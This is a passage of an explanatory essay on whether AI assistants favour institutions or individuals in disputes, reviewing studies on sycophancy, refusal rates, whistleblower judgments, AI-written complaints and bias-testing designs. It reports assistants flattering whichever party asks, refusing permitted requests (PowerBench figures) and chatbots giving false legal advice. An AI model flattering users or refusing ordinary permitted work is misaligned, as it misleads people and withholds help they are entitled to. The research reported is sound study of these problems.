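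In one of those experiments, the advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A calm, balanced tone may therefore make biased advice more persuasive. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view.

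Newer models still do this, though how much depends on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave each model both sides of 1,000 Reddit conflicts in separate conversations and asked whether the narrator was at fault. They counted how often the model cleared both narrators. They tested the public chat websites and the *API*, the connection that programmers use to build a model into their own software.

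| Model | Cleared both sides through the API | Cleared both sides on the chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Clearing both narrators isn't strictly a contradiction, since a model might think nobody did anything wrong, but Reddit's readers had blamed one of them in these cases. Each narrator may also have left out the worst facts, in which case the model judged two different stories fairly. Christian and Mazor's experiment rules out that explanation for their own models, which always saw both accounts.

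Most research on sycophancy has tested models through the API. For three of these four models, that would have understated the problem ordinary users face.

Assistants can also stay neutral out of tact. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged an opinion on its own with how they replied to a user who held it. Models that partly agreed in the first setting often agreed fully in the second or took no position. An assistant that tells a manager "both perspectives have merit" may have weighed the evidence, or it may be responding this way to avoid saying that the employee has a point.

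### Who gains from an agreeable assistant

Sycophancy favors whichever party is using the assistant. An assistant will probably sympathize with the nurse if she describes her suspension, and with her manager if he describes it as a response to a breach of confidentiality. His rank may make little difference, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a user's claimed expertise hardly affected how often small models agreed with wrong answers to exam questions.

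Even if assistants flatter both sides of a dispute equally, the institution may benefit more because more of its people can consult them. When a nurse complains about her employer, the manager, the personnel department, the lawyer and the press officer can each ask an assistant about her, and some of them write official documents. The encouragement an assistant gives the nurse stays in her chat history. But if the person investigating her complaint already doubts it and asks for help drafting the findings, an agreeable assistant will help make the case for rejecting it. The result becomes an official finding that other assistants may later cite.

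Klem and Peters's results suggest another inequality. Large organizations often build their own tools through the API, while most individuals use the website, so with three of the four models the organization would get franker advice. A hospital that learns early that its case is weak can settle, but a nurse who has heard only that she is right may turn down a reasonable offer. This is speculative, since nobody has compared how the two kinds of user fare in real disputes, and DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern.

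Agreement can also hurt a complainant whose grievance is justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an invented example in which a tenant says that a landlord ignored black mold for six months and that the tenant's daughter became ill. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings with reviews from several fake accounts. A sycophantic answer goes along with the plan. The better answer accepts the grievance but objects to the plan, and suggests one honest, documented review, a report to the housing authorities and perhaps a lawyer. These steps would probably do the landlord more damage than the fake reviews.

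### Assistants that the institution runs

Many complaints first reach a chatbot run by the institution they are about. Airlines, banks and phone companies use chatbots for customer service, and employers use them to answer questions about pay, leave and workplace rules. The complainant is the user, so sycophancy should work in her favor, but the institution writes the chatbot's instructions and chooses the documents it reads.

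OpenAI's rules rank a business's instructions above the user's, and Anthropic's constitution lets a business restrict what Claude discusses. But Anthropic sets some limits that a business can't remove. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also refuse to deceive users in ways that harm their interests, or to help with illegal acts against them. Under these rules, a hospital could confine a staff chatbot to questions about holidays and payroll, but a nurse who asked about falsified records should at least learn that she has to go somewhere else. A company that runs an open model on its own computers isn't bound by such rules unless it agreed to them in a license.

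The choice of documents an assistant searches may affect its answers more than any instruction. A personnel chatbot that searches only the staff handbook will answer a question about a complaint by describing the internal procedure. It may never mention the regulator, the union or the deadline for going to a tribunal, even if nobody told it to hide them. An employee would struggle to notice the omission, because every sentence in the answer could be accurate.

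A chatbot can also obstruct a complaint by failing to recognize it. In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described customers stuck in "doom loops" of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. Banks have legal duties when a customer disputes a charge, and the bureau warned that a chatbot might not recognize the dispute. Most of those chatbots were simpler than current assistants, which are far better at understanding complaints in ordinary words.

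*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a well-known legal case about a company's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled. Air Canada's policy, explained on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. The airline refused to pay the difference, so Moffatt filed a claim with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

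Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

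The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot's answer came before the release of ChatGPT. But it shows that an institution's own assistant can make a mistake in the customer's favor, and the institution may then have to honor it. A screenshot and the publication of the correct policy both helped Moffatt win. If the chatbot had wrongly said that no bereavement fare existed, Moffatt would probably have paid full price without knowing there was anything to dispute. Mistakes against the user are less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so court cases can't show which kind is more common.

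In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners had told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal there. The workers and tenants who would have lost out weren't in the conversation, which made the mistakes less visible. The cause could have been sycophancy towards business owners or ordinary error, and a handful of examples isn't enough to tell which.

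Institutions can also set up a chatbot to make complaining easier. Spot, which launched in 2018, used techniques from memory research to interview people about harassment at work. It then produced a dated report that they could keep or send to their employer, anonymously or not. Employers paid for a version that managed the reports.

### Companies in front of AI judges

In court, being an institution can be a disadvantage. In a 1989 study by Valerie Hans and David Ermann, students read about workers who became ill after clearing a site for either "Mr. Jones" or "the Jones Corporation". The facts were otherwise the same, but the students judged the corporation more reckless and awarded higher damages against it. Robert MacCoun found in 1996 that wealth didn't explain this kind of difference. Mock jurors treated a rich individual much like a poor one, and a corporation more harshly than either.

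Models may have learned a similar attitude. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on an employment discrimination case against either an ordinary company or a prestigious one. All five awarded more against the prestigious company. ChatGPT 5 Instant's average award rose from $12.5 million to $24.8 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. Liu estimates that human jurors show a roughly threefold difference, and only Gemini's was that large.

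This suggests that prestige doesn't protect a company from an AI judge, but both defendants were companies, so the result isn't evidence of how the models would treat a company compared with an individual. The higher awards may not reflect bias, since a model could reasonably assume that employees of a prestigious firm earn more and therefore lost more. Each figure is also an average of only about ten answers, and Gemini's awards against companies ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

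An individual's prestige had less effect. DeepSeek gave a doctor who had stolen from patients about a year longer in prison than a receptionist who had done the same. The other models that answered gave the two nearly equal sentences.

The same study found some sympathy for victims. Models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points in research on people. But the story stated as fact that the classmate broke it. A complainant usually has to establish that there was any harm, and a model that rates known victims more favorably may still treat an unproven claim of harm as doubtful.

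Other evidence suggests that sympathy barely influences an AI judge's verdict. In "Judge AI" (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o versions of a war crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and which side the precedent favored. GPT-4o followed the precedent and largely ignored the sympathetic details, while the human judges had done roughly the opposite. Such a judge would enforce the rules against a hospital as readily as against a nurse. But in many workplace disputes, those rules include a contract and a handbook that the employer wrote.

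An AI judge might also favor the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* checked for this bias in the models it used to grade other systems' answers, and none showed a significant preference for its own developer. This is only mildly reassuring, because grading a paragraph is a much smaller task than deciding a lawsuit.

No published study appears to have given an AI judge the same case twice, once with a company as the defendant and once with an individual. The question is becoming practical, since the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued only on paper. A human arbitrator reviews each decision. These disputes are mostly between businesses, so they will provide little evidence about how such a system treats an individual's complaint against a company.

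## Whether assistants help people act against institutions

People in a dispute often want help with a letter or a plan rather than a judgment about who is right. An assistant might tell a patient that the nurse's accusation is "unresolved" and still write the nurse an excellent letter to a regulator, while another might believe the nurse and give her bad advice.

### Requests to gain or take power

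A complaint is partly an attempt to change how much power somebody has. If the nurse's complaint succeeds, a regulator may restrict what her hospital can do, and the ward manager may lose her job. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models respond to requests that shift power, using 192 invented requests of each of three types. It also included 192 control requests, such as requests for dark fiction, that shift no power but that a cautious assistant might refuse anyway. All four sets had the same mix of settings and users.

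| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something that shifts no power (control) | 20.3% |

Every model refused most often when the user wanted to take power and least often when nobody would lose power. But refusal rates for requests to shift power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models.

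A complaint is probably most like a request to reduce someone else's power, since the nurse would gain little herself if her manager were dismissed. The models helped with about six in seven of those requests. They might help with more real complaints, because the researchers didn't write these requests as reports of wrongdoing, and models may be more willing to help a user who has a good reason. But partial help counted as help, so a letter full of caveats would have counted too.

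Martorell and colleagues found that models refused 13.8% of requests to take power when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. This doesn't show that models protect institutions, because the study sorted targets into individuals, groups and societies, with no separate category for institutions such as hospitals. Taking power from a society is also more like a coup than like a complaint against an institution.

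Models also refused more power-shifting requests set in government than in the average setting, which could affect someone complaining about a police force. But the control requests showed a similar, though less certain, pattern, so models may be more careful about government in general.

One result goes against the idea that assistants favor the powerful. When the researchers pooled the three types of power request, the odds of refusal rose by 36% with each step from a newcomer to an established user to a dominant one. If a newcomer's request had a 10% chance of refusal, the same request from a dominant user would have about a 17% chance. The evidence is weak because the effect didn't show up clearly in any single type of request. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, and in a preliminary test of eight models, turning it on lowered refusals.

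### How models see whistleblowers

Models seem to rate whistleblowers more favorably than people do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a scenario that other researchers had already tested on two groups of people. In it, a doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The people and the models rated the doctor's character and motives on a six-point scale.

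On average, the models rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm a colleague 1.07 points lower. They also rated self-interest lower and sense of duty higher. All five models rated a doctor who reported the fraud as keener to help others than one who stayed silent, but people did not.

The models and the people agreed more closely about the doctor's character. Both generally rated reporting above silence, and rated reports to the hospital or a regulator highest. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave a doctor who went to the press almost exactly the same rating as one who stayed silent.

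A November 2026 follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), found a similar pattern in newer models. Wu and Shi tested Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Compared with people, all five models rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned for others and less hostile.

This good opinion may be easy to change. Wu and Shi also asked Gemma to explain, in its own words, why an insurance employee had reported colleagues for misleading customers. Gemma mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 0% to 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's. When they added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. A hospital that tells reporters about the nurse's missed promotion could therefore strongly influence how an assistant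 describes her.

Approval of a whistleblower in a story doesn't guarantee useful advice to a real one, because the story states as fact that the fraud happened, and a real adviser doesn't know that. The models were also answering a survey as simulated people, not advising someone who could lose a job. The nurse needs to know which regulator handles staffing records, how long she has to file a claim and whether she may keep her photographs. An encouraging assistant might even serve her worse than a skeptical one if it doesn't mention retaliation, which affected more than half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

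### Where to report

The nurse could take her photographs to the hospital's own complaints office, a regulator, a lawyer or a newspaper. Whether the law protects her may depend on whom she tells first. In the United States, Paul Somers reported suspected securities violations to senior managers at Digital Realty Trust, and the company fired him before he had told the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation didn't cover him, because it applies only to people who have reported to the commission. An older law protected internal reports, but he had missed its deadline for filing a complaint.

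"Raise it with your manager first" therefore sounds neutral but can lead an employee to lose a legal right. It can still be good advice, because British law protects reports to an employer more readily than reports to the press, and an internal report might resolve an honest misunderstanding, for example if the hospital shows the nurse its agency invoices. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them, which suggests that at least some companies act on the reports.

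Reporting misconduct internally also warns the institution. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes a US Justice Department program that pays whistleblowers. According to the firm, the program can give companies and whistleblowers each a reason to report misconduct before the other does, and its large awards may make it harder for companies to persuade employees to report internally. An assistant that sent every employee to the internal hotline would give the company a head start in reporting to the department.

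No systematic test appears to have measured where assistants send whistleblowers or how often their legal advice is right, but there are anecdotes of errors. In Radical Compliance's *My ChatGPT Compliance Misadventure*, a writer checked ChatGPT's description of Latvia's whistleblower law against the text and found that it had the law's name and year of adoption wrong.

An assistant may also fail to correct a mistake in the user's question. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for tax-free savings. It gave confident advice without pointing out that the allowance was £20,000. Similarly, a nurse who wrongly believes she has six months to file a claim, and asks how best to use them, could get an otherwise sensible plan that misses the actual deadline.

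Assistants send some people to independent help. Halgand-Mishra, in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, reports that several whistleblowers approached The Signals Network, an organization that supports them, because ChatGPT had recommended it. But Halgand-Mishra, who runs the organization, tells whistleblowers not to share anything sensitive with chatbots. Chatbot companies may keep the conversations, and courts can order people to hand them over.

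The whistleblower lawyer Dave Jochnowitz makes a similar argument in an interview with Rastello in *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI*. Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but a judge in Manhattan had just ruled that a defendant couldn't keep documents he wrote with a public AI service confidential, even though he had sent them to his lawyers. If other courts agree, a hospital that the nurse sues might obtain everything she typed, including her doubts about her own evidence.

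Jochnowitz also says that clients' first emails increasingly sound alike because AI writes them, and that they promise a "high-stakes" case and "significant leverage". He would rather hear what the person saw. He has a professional interest in recommending lawyers, but he points out that most lawyers who take whistleblower cases will assess a case for free.

### Whether models prefer inaction

An assistant could help an institution just by advising people to wait. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set harms and benefits against moral rules, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. Most models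 also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

A general preference for inaction is hard to separate from a preference for a particular result. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, dealt with this by writing each dilemma in two versions. In one version of the nurse's case, she might have a report ready, and the question would be whether she should send it. In the other, a colleague might be about to send the report, and the question would be whether she should stop him. A model that favors informing the regulator should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Answering "no" to both shows a preference for inaction, whatever the result.

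The researchers tested eight models on 218 pairs, and the share of double "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Within each of three model families, the larger model gave fewer. They also tested five more models:

| Model | Did nothing in both versions | Acted in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
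| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |

These figures probably exaggerate how often the bias would affect ordinary advice. The researchers chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagreed. In a random sample of all their usable dilemmas, the average for these five models was 7.5%, compared with 16.6% in the chosen set. The models also had to answer with a single word. When the original eight models could reason step by step first, their average fell from 30.0% to 14.0%. An assistant that reasons before answering may therefore have only a modest preference for inaction.

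In some situations, models recommend action more than people do. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) collected 3,652 pieces of advice for someone who had received an abusive message online. Active steps, such as reporting the harasser or seeking support, made up 65% of the models' suggestions, compared with 44% of those from mental health professionals and 26% of those from other people. The rest mostly involved avoidance, such as ignoring or blocking the harasser.

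The same models might be more cautious with the nurse, because reporting an employer can end a career, while reporting an abusive stranger carries little risk. Advice to wait could still help her complaint, since she may have a much better case after another month of photographs, as long as she doesn't miss a deadline.

### AI-written complaints about banks

The best evidence of what happens when people act on AI help comes from US consumer finance. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analyzes 1,134,512 complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between March 2015 and March 2024. The data cover how the company responded and whether it offered relief, such as a refund or a non-monetary remedy.

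The researchers used detection software to identify complaints that AI had probably written or edited. The share was close to zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose to 9.8% by March 2024. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* gives higher estimates for January to August 2024, including 17.4% in California. Its state estimates range from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas.

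Among complaints made after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief in 49.3% of those probably written with AI and 39.9% of those probably written without it. AI users may differ from other people in ways that affect their chances, so Shin and colleagues used *instrumental variables*. This method requires something that makes people more likely to use AI but has no other effect on the company's decision. They used how many households in each complainant's zip code had internet access and how many residents there spoke a language other than English at home.

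By this method, AI help raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9. The two facts didn't predict relief in the years before ChatGPT, which supports the method. But something else could have changed in those areas after 2022. The people who used AI also seemed to be those who would otherwise have done worse, so the researchers call AI help an "equalizer".

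Three experiments with a total of 1,010 people tested whether better writing could explain the effect. Participants acted as complaint handlers and read real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts. On a seven-point scale, they rated themselves 0.17 to 0.32 points more likely to offer compensation for the edited versions. The increase was smallest in the experiment where the edited and original complaints were equally long.

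This is direct evidence that assistants help individuals against institutions, though only in disputes with financial firms. The advantage may also shrink as well-written complaints become common, if handlers favor them partly because they stand out.

It could also shrink if companies use AI to decide complaints. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite real complaints to the same bureau in the styles of people of different ages, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. Changing relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style. In new complaints that Priest had set aside for the main test, the rates at which groups were awarded money differed by no more than half a percentage point.

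The systems made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. But with a reader like this, an assistant would help the nurse more by asking whether she has the dates and shift numbers than by improving her prose. People who write badly and have no assistant would also be at less of a disadvantage.

### Claims in tribunals and courts

Tribunals and courts have formal requirements that good writing alone can't satisfy. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes an Indian chatbot that helps consumers file complaints. It reports that authorities often reject complaints because they contain misstatements, are filed in the wrong jurisdiction or fail to meet a legal requirement. Many people would never discover such mistakes without help, so even a simple assistant could make a large difference.

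Assistants can also add mistakes to a person's case. In 2023, Felicity Harber appealed to a British tax tribunal against a penalty and cited nine earlier decisions that AI had invented. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were fake, but she lost. In 2025, Australia's Fair Work Commission dismissed a claim against Branden Deysel's former employer that he had prepared with ChatGPT. He had filed it about two and a half years after his job ended, although the deadline was 21 days.

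Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many of the cases involve people without lawyers, but many others involve lawyers. The database can't show how often AI-drafted claims contain errors, because a judge has little reason to mention AI when a claim is sound.

Making claims easier to draft also creates more work for the people who read them. Adam Hatcher, the president of the Fair Work Commission, has linked part of a rise in its caseload to AI. Some of the extra claims will be hopeless and others will come from people with good cases who couldn't previously afford to bring them, but all of them lengthen the wait for everyone.

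### Who gains more from cheap drafting

In "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why neutral rules can still favor institutions. He distinguished *one-shotters*, who rarely go to court, from *repeat players*, who go often. The nurse may sue an employer once in her life, while a large hospital group always has several cases in progress.

Galanter argued that repeat players have advantages even before a perfectly fair judge. They write the contracts, keep the records, know the officials and can hire specialists. They can also settle the cases they might lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so over time the courts' published decisions tend to favor them. Delays in overloaded courts also usually help whoever already holds the disputed money, because the other side has to wait for it.

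Galanter called his essay "speculations", and the stronger party's advantage may be smaller than it suggests. In 1987, Stanton Wheeler and colleagues examined a century of state supreme court cases and found that the stronger party had an edge of only about five percentage points. But appeals are a small, unusual selection of disputes that leaves out people who gave up or settled early.

AI drafting mainly reduces one of these advantages, easy access to people who can write legal documents. It doesn't give the nurse the hospital's payroll records, and if it lengthens the queue, it adds to the hospital's advantage from delay.

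Institutions can use the same tools. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, had people and models write emails as a personnel officer handling difficult situations at work. As scored by GPT-4o, people succeeded in 23.5% of the scenarios and models in 48% to 54%. People's emails could score higher still after a model rewrote them. A model may favor writing that resembles its own, so the gap could be smaller with human readers. Yong, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, studied whether models could help hospitals answer patients' complaints.

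Suppose the nurse has a 40% chance of winning £2,000, so her claim is worth £800 on average. If a lawyer charges £1,000 to prepare it, she loses money by suing. If an assistant does it for £20, suing makes sense. Suppose also that the hospital's cost of defending the claim falls from £500 to £50. The most it would pay to settle a serious claim like hers then falls from £1,300 (the £800 it expects to lose plus £500 in costs) to £850. Both sides have saved money, but the nurse has gained more because she previously had no realistic claim.

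The result could differ in a larger case. If the hospital's lawyers ask for thousands of documents and the hearing is two years away, a cheap first draft won't help her much. She may settle for a few hundred pounds because she has no salary.

Galanter thought that one-shotters could do better by organizing into groups that act as repeat players, such as trade unions. A union can keep records of earlier disputes and choose a strong case to fight. An assistant that helps a hundred nurses separately doesn't create such a group, although it could tell each of them to contact the union. The Horizon claimants gained a similar advantage by suing the Post Office together, which got them technical records that even a well-written letter from one person was unlikely to produce.

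## How to test an assistant for this bias and reduce it

The closest experiments to a label-swap test of the nurse's case involved scenarios about birthdays, shops and quarrelling professors. A newspaper or a trade union could afford to run a direct test, and a developer could repeat it to check whether a proposed fix works.

### The nurse's case with the parties exchanged

The test needs roles that either party could fill. Swapping the names in the original story wouldn't make sense, because a nurse has no press office or internal review. One party can be the accuser, who says the official record lists two nurses too many on each of six nights. The other can be the record-keeper, who says those two nurses came from an agency and reports having checked the record and found nothing wrong.

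In one version, the nurse is the accuser and the hospital is the record-keeper. In the other, the hospital accuses a nurse whose job was to keep the record. The rest of the wording stays the same. A tester can then vary three more things:

- who is asking: a bystander, the accuser or the record-keeper
- who holds documents: the accuser has photographs, or the record-keeper has the agency's invoices
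- how strong the documents are: they cover one night, all six nights, or all six nights with written confirmation from the agency

With two ways of assigning the parties, this makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 versions, or 18 matched pairs. At 200 runs per version, the tester collects 7,200 answers. Christian and Mazor also presented each dispute in both orders, because models can favor whichever account comes first.

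Varying who asks separates sycophancy from any preference for institutions. Varying who holds the documents matters because Lee found that the same medical report could help a student and a professor by very different amounts. Varying the strength of the documents exposes a model that seems unbiased only because it calls every dispute "unresolved". Such a model would treat the nurse and the hospital identically, but its answer wouldn't change when the agency confirmed in writing that it had sent nobody.

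Adding a version that calls the parties "Person D" and "Person Q", as Christian and Mazor did to hide which party was the user, would also help. If the answers differ between the nurse and the hospital, this version can show whether the model gives the hospital more trust than an unnamed party or the nurse less.

Because this design fixes the evidence, it can't detect a bias in which documents an assistant finds. A tester could partly check for this by giving the assistant forty reprints of the hospital's statement and one post by the nurse, then repeating the test with the duplicates removed. Kumar and Chopra argue that deference to sources and agreement with users need separate evaluation, so some versions should put a party's account in a retrieved document and others should put it in the user's message.

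### What to score

| Feature | What to record |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the answer backs the accuser, the record-keeper, both equally or neither |
| Hedging | Whose statements come with "claims" or "alleges", and whose with "found" or "confirmed" |
| Omissions | Which facts from a fixed list appear, such as the photographs or the missing invoices |
| Burden of proof | Which party should produce more evidence, according to the answer |
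| Refusal | Whether the assistant declines to discuss the dispute or only refers the user elsewhere |

Comparing only the assistant's verdicts would miss much of the bias. An assistant might call the dispute unresolved in every run, yet mention the photographs in 90% of its answers when the hospital took them and in 60% when the nurse did. It might also say that the nurse "would need to provide further evidence" but never say the same of the hospital.

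Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which party is which. A tester can replace both names with letters before scoring. This is especially important if another model does the scoring, since it may share the bias.

Refusals need care because it is tempting to throw them out. Suppose the assistant gives these answers:

| Accuser | Backs the accuser | Backs the record-keeper | Declines to answer |
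|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60 | 20 | 120 |
| Hospital | 150 | 50 | 0 |

The assistant supports the hospital in 150 of 200 runs and the nurse in only 60. It looks even-handed if you count only the answers that contain a verdict, because the accuser wins 75% of those in both rows.

Something similar happened in Lee's dispute between a dog's owner and a cat's owner. GPT blamed the dog's owner in 177 of 200 runs when it knew nothing about either person, and in 146 after Lee gave them jobs. Nearly all the other runs blamed neither owner more than the other. Anyone who counted only the runs that singled out one owner would have found the dog's owner at fault in 99% of them without the jobs and 100% with them, and would have concluded that the jobs made no difference. In Lee's sleeping-bag scenario, leaving out refusals would have removed 277 of Claude's 800 runs and left one of the four versions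 with only six answers.

Averages across disputes can also mislead. Christian and Mazor point out that a bias towards one user doesn't make up for a bias against another. If an assistant wrongly backs a university in one dispute and an employee in the next, its average bias may be zero even though it was unfair to one side in each.

### Reading a 14-point difference

Suppose the model sides with the record-keeper in 124 of 200 runs (62%) when the record-keeper is the hospital, and in 96 of 200 runs (48%) when it is the nurse. The difference is 14 percentage points. Models answer somewhat randomly, so another 400 runs would give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

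√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 4 to 24 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the true difference could be small enough that few users would notice it, or large enough to change the outcome for one user in five. With only 50 runs of each version, the same percentages would give an interval from about −5 to 33 points, which is compatible with no difference.

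Kumar and Chopra used a slightly different formula, the Newcombe interval, for most of their comparisons. It works better when a percentage is close to 0 or 100. Here it gives a range of about 4 to 23.

If the version with letters produced 50%, calling the record-keeper a hospital would have raised the figure by 12 points and calling it a nurse would have lowered it by 2. Most of the gap would then come from extra trust in the hospital, although both differences would have wide uncertainty intervals.

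A tester who checks all 18 pairs should expect about one to show a "significant" difference by luck, even if the model has no bias. Lee used a standard correction for this. The interval describes only how the model responds to this text about this ward, however many times the test is run. A claim about institutions in general would need dozens of disputes involving employers, universities and police forces; Christian and Mazor used 60.

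### Why the right difference may not be zero

An assistant that trusts a hospital's record more than a nurse's isn't necessarily making a mistake, because several people may have checked the hospital's record. A tester therefore also needs disputes in which somebody has established what happened.

In those disputes, the tester can ask the model how likely the record is to be accurate. Suppose its answers average 62% for records kept by hospitals and 48% for records kept by nurses. If 65% of the hospitals' records and 45% of the nurses' turned out to be accurate, the model's 14-point gap is too small, since the actual gap is 20 points. If 55% of both were accurate, the model overrates the hospitals' records by 7 points and underrates the nurses' by 7.

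The tester should also count true complaints that the model rejects separately from false complaints that it accepts, because a model can reduce either kind of mistake by always taking the same side.

Suitable cases are hard to find. Models have been trained on accounts of how the Post Office scandal ended, so the tester needs obscure disputes or ones that ended after the model's training, and should supply only documents from before the outcome. The outcome also has to rest on evidence that the institution didn't control. If the tester treats a hospital's own review as the truth, a model that always accepts the hospital's account will get a perfect score. Invented cases avoid this problem because the tester decides what happened, but they can't show how often real hospitals are right.

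### Remedies with measured effects

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to think about its sources. Schuster and colleagues found that such a prompt reduced the influence of repetition but usually didn't eliminate it. The prompt is unlikely to help the nurse much against a hospital, because the models' original ranking puts official sources first.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, and trained a copy of it on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables. The original model answered each question without any repetition, and the copy learned to give similar answers whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. The training minimized

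0.2 × (distance from the original's answers without repetition) + 0.8 × (distance from those same answers when a table is repeated)

where "distance" measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The training examples used newspapers and private people, while the test used government offices and social media users, so the copy couldn't simply have memorized how to treat particular kinds of source.

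The training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

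This remedy would help against anyone who floods the web with copies of the same text, possibly including a hospital whose press release is widely reprinted. But it doesn't reduce deference to institutions, and it slightly increased that deference in cases between an individual and a government office. It might also lead a model to discount a second nurse who saw the rotas independently, if her account closely resembled the first nurse's.

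Kumar and Chopra targeted the deference itself by removing the models' internal pattern for a source's endorsement. This time, they averaged the pattern over right and wrong answers. This table shows how often each model followed a "verified source" that gave a wrong answer to a trivia question.

| Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% | 44.0% |
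| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% | 55.8% |

The effect was large in Qwen3.5, moderate in three models and negligible in Gemma-4. Standard tests of general knowledge (300 questions) and arithmetic (200 questions) showed no loss of ability, but they were too small to rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 points.

The researchers also didn't check whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right. This matters for complaints because an assistant that no longer gives weight to verified sources might ignore a regulator's inspection that confirms the nurse's account. Kumar and Chopra suggest that future tests measure both how well models reject false claims and how well they use correct evidence. Only someone with access to a model's internals can alter it this way, so the nurse can't do this to ChatGPT.

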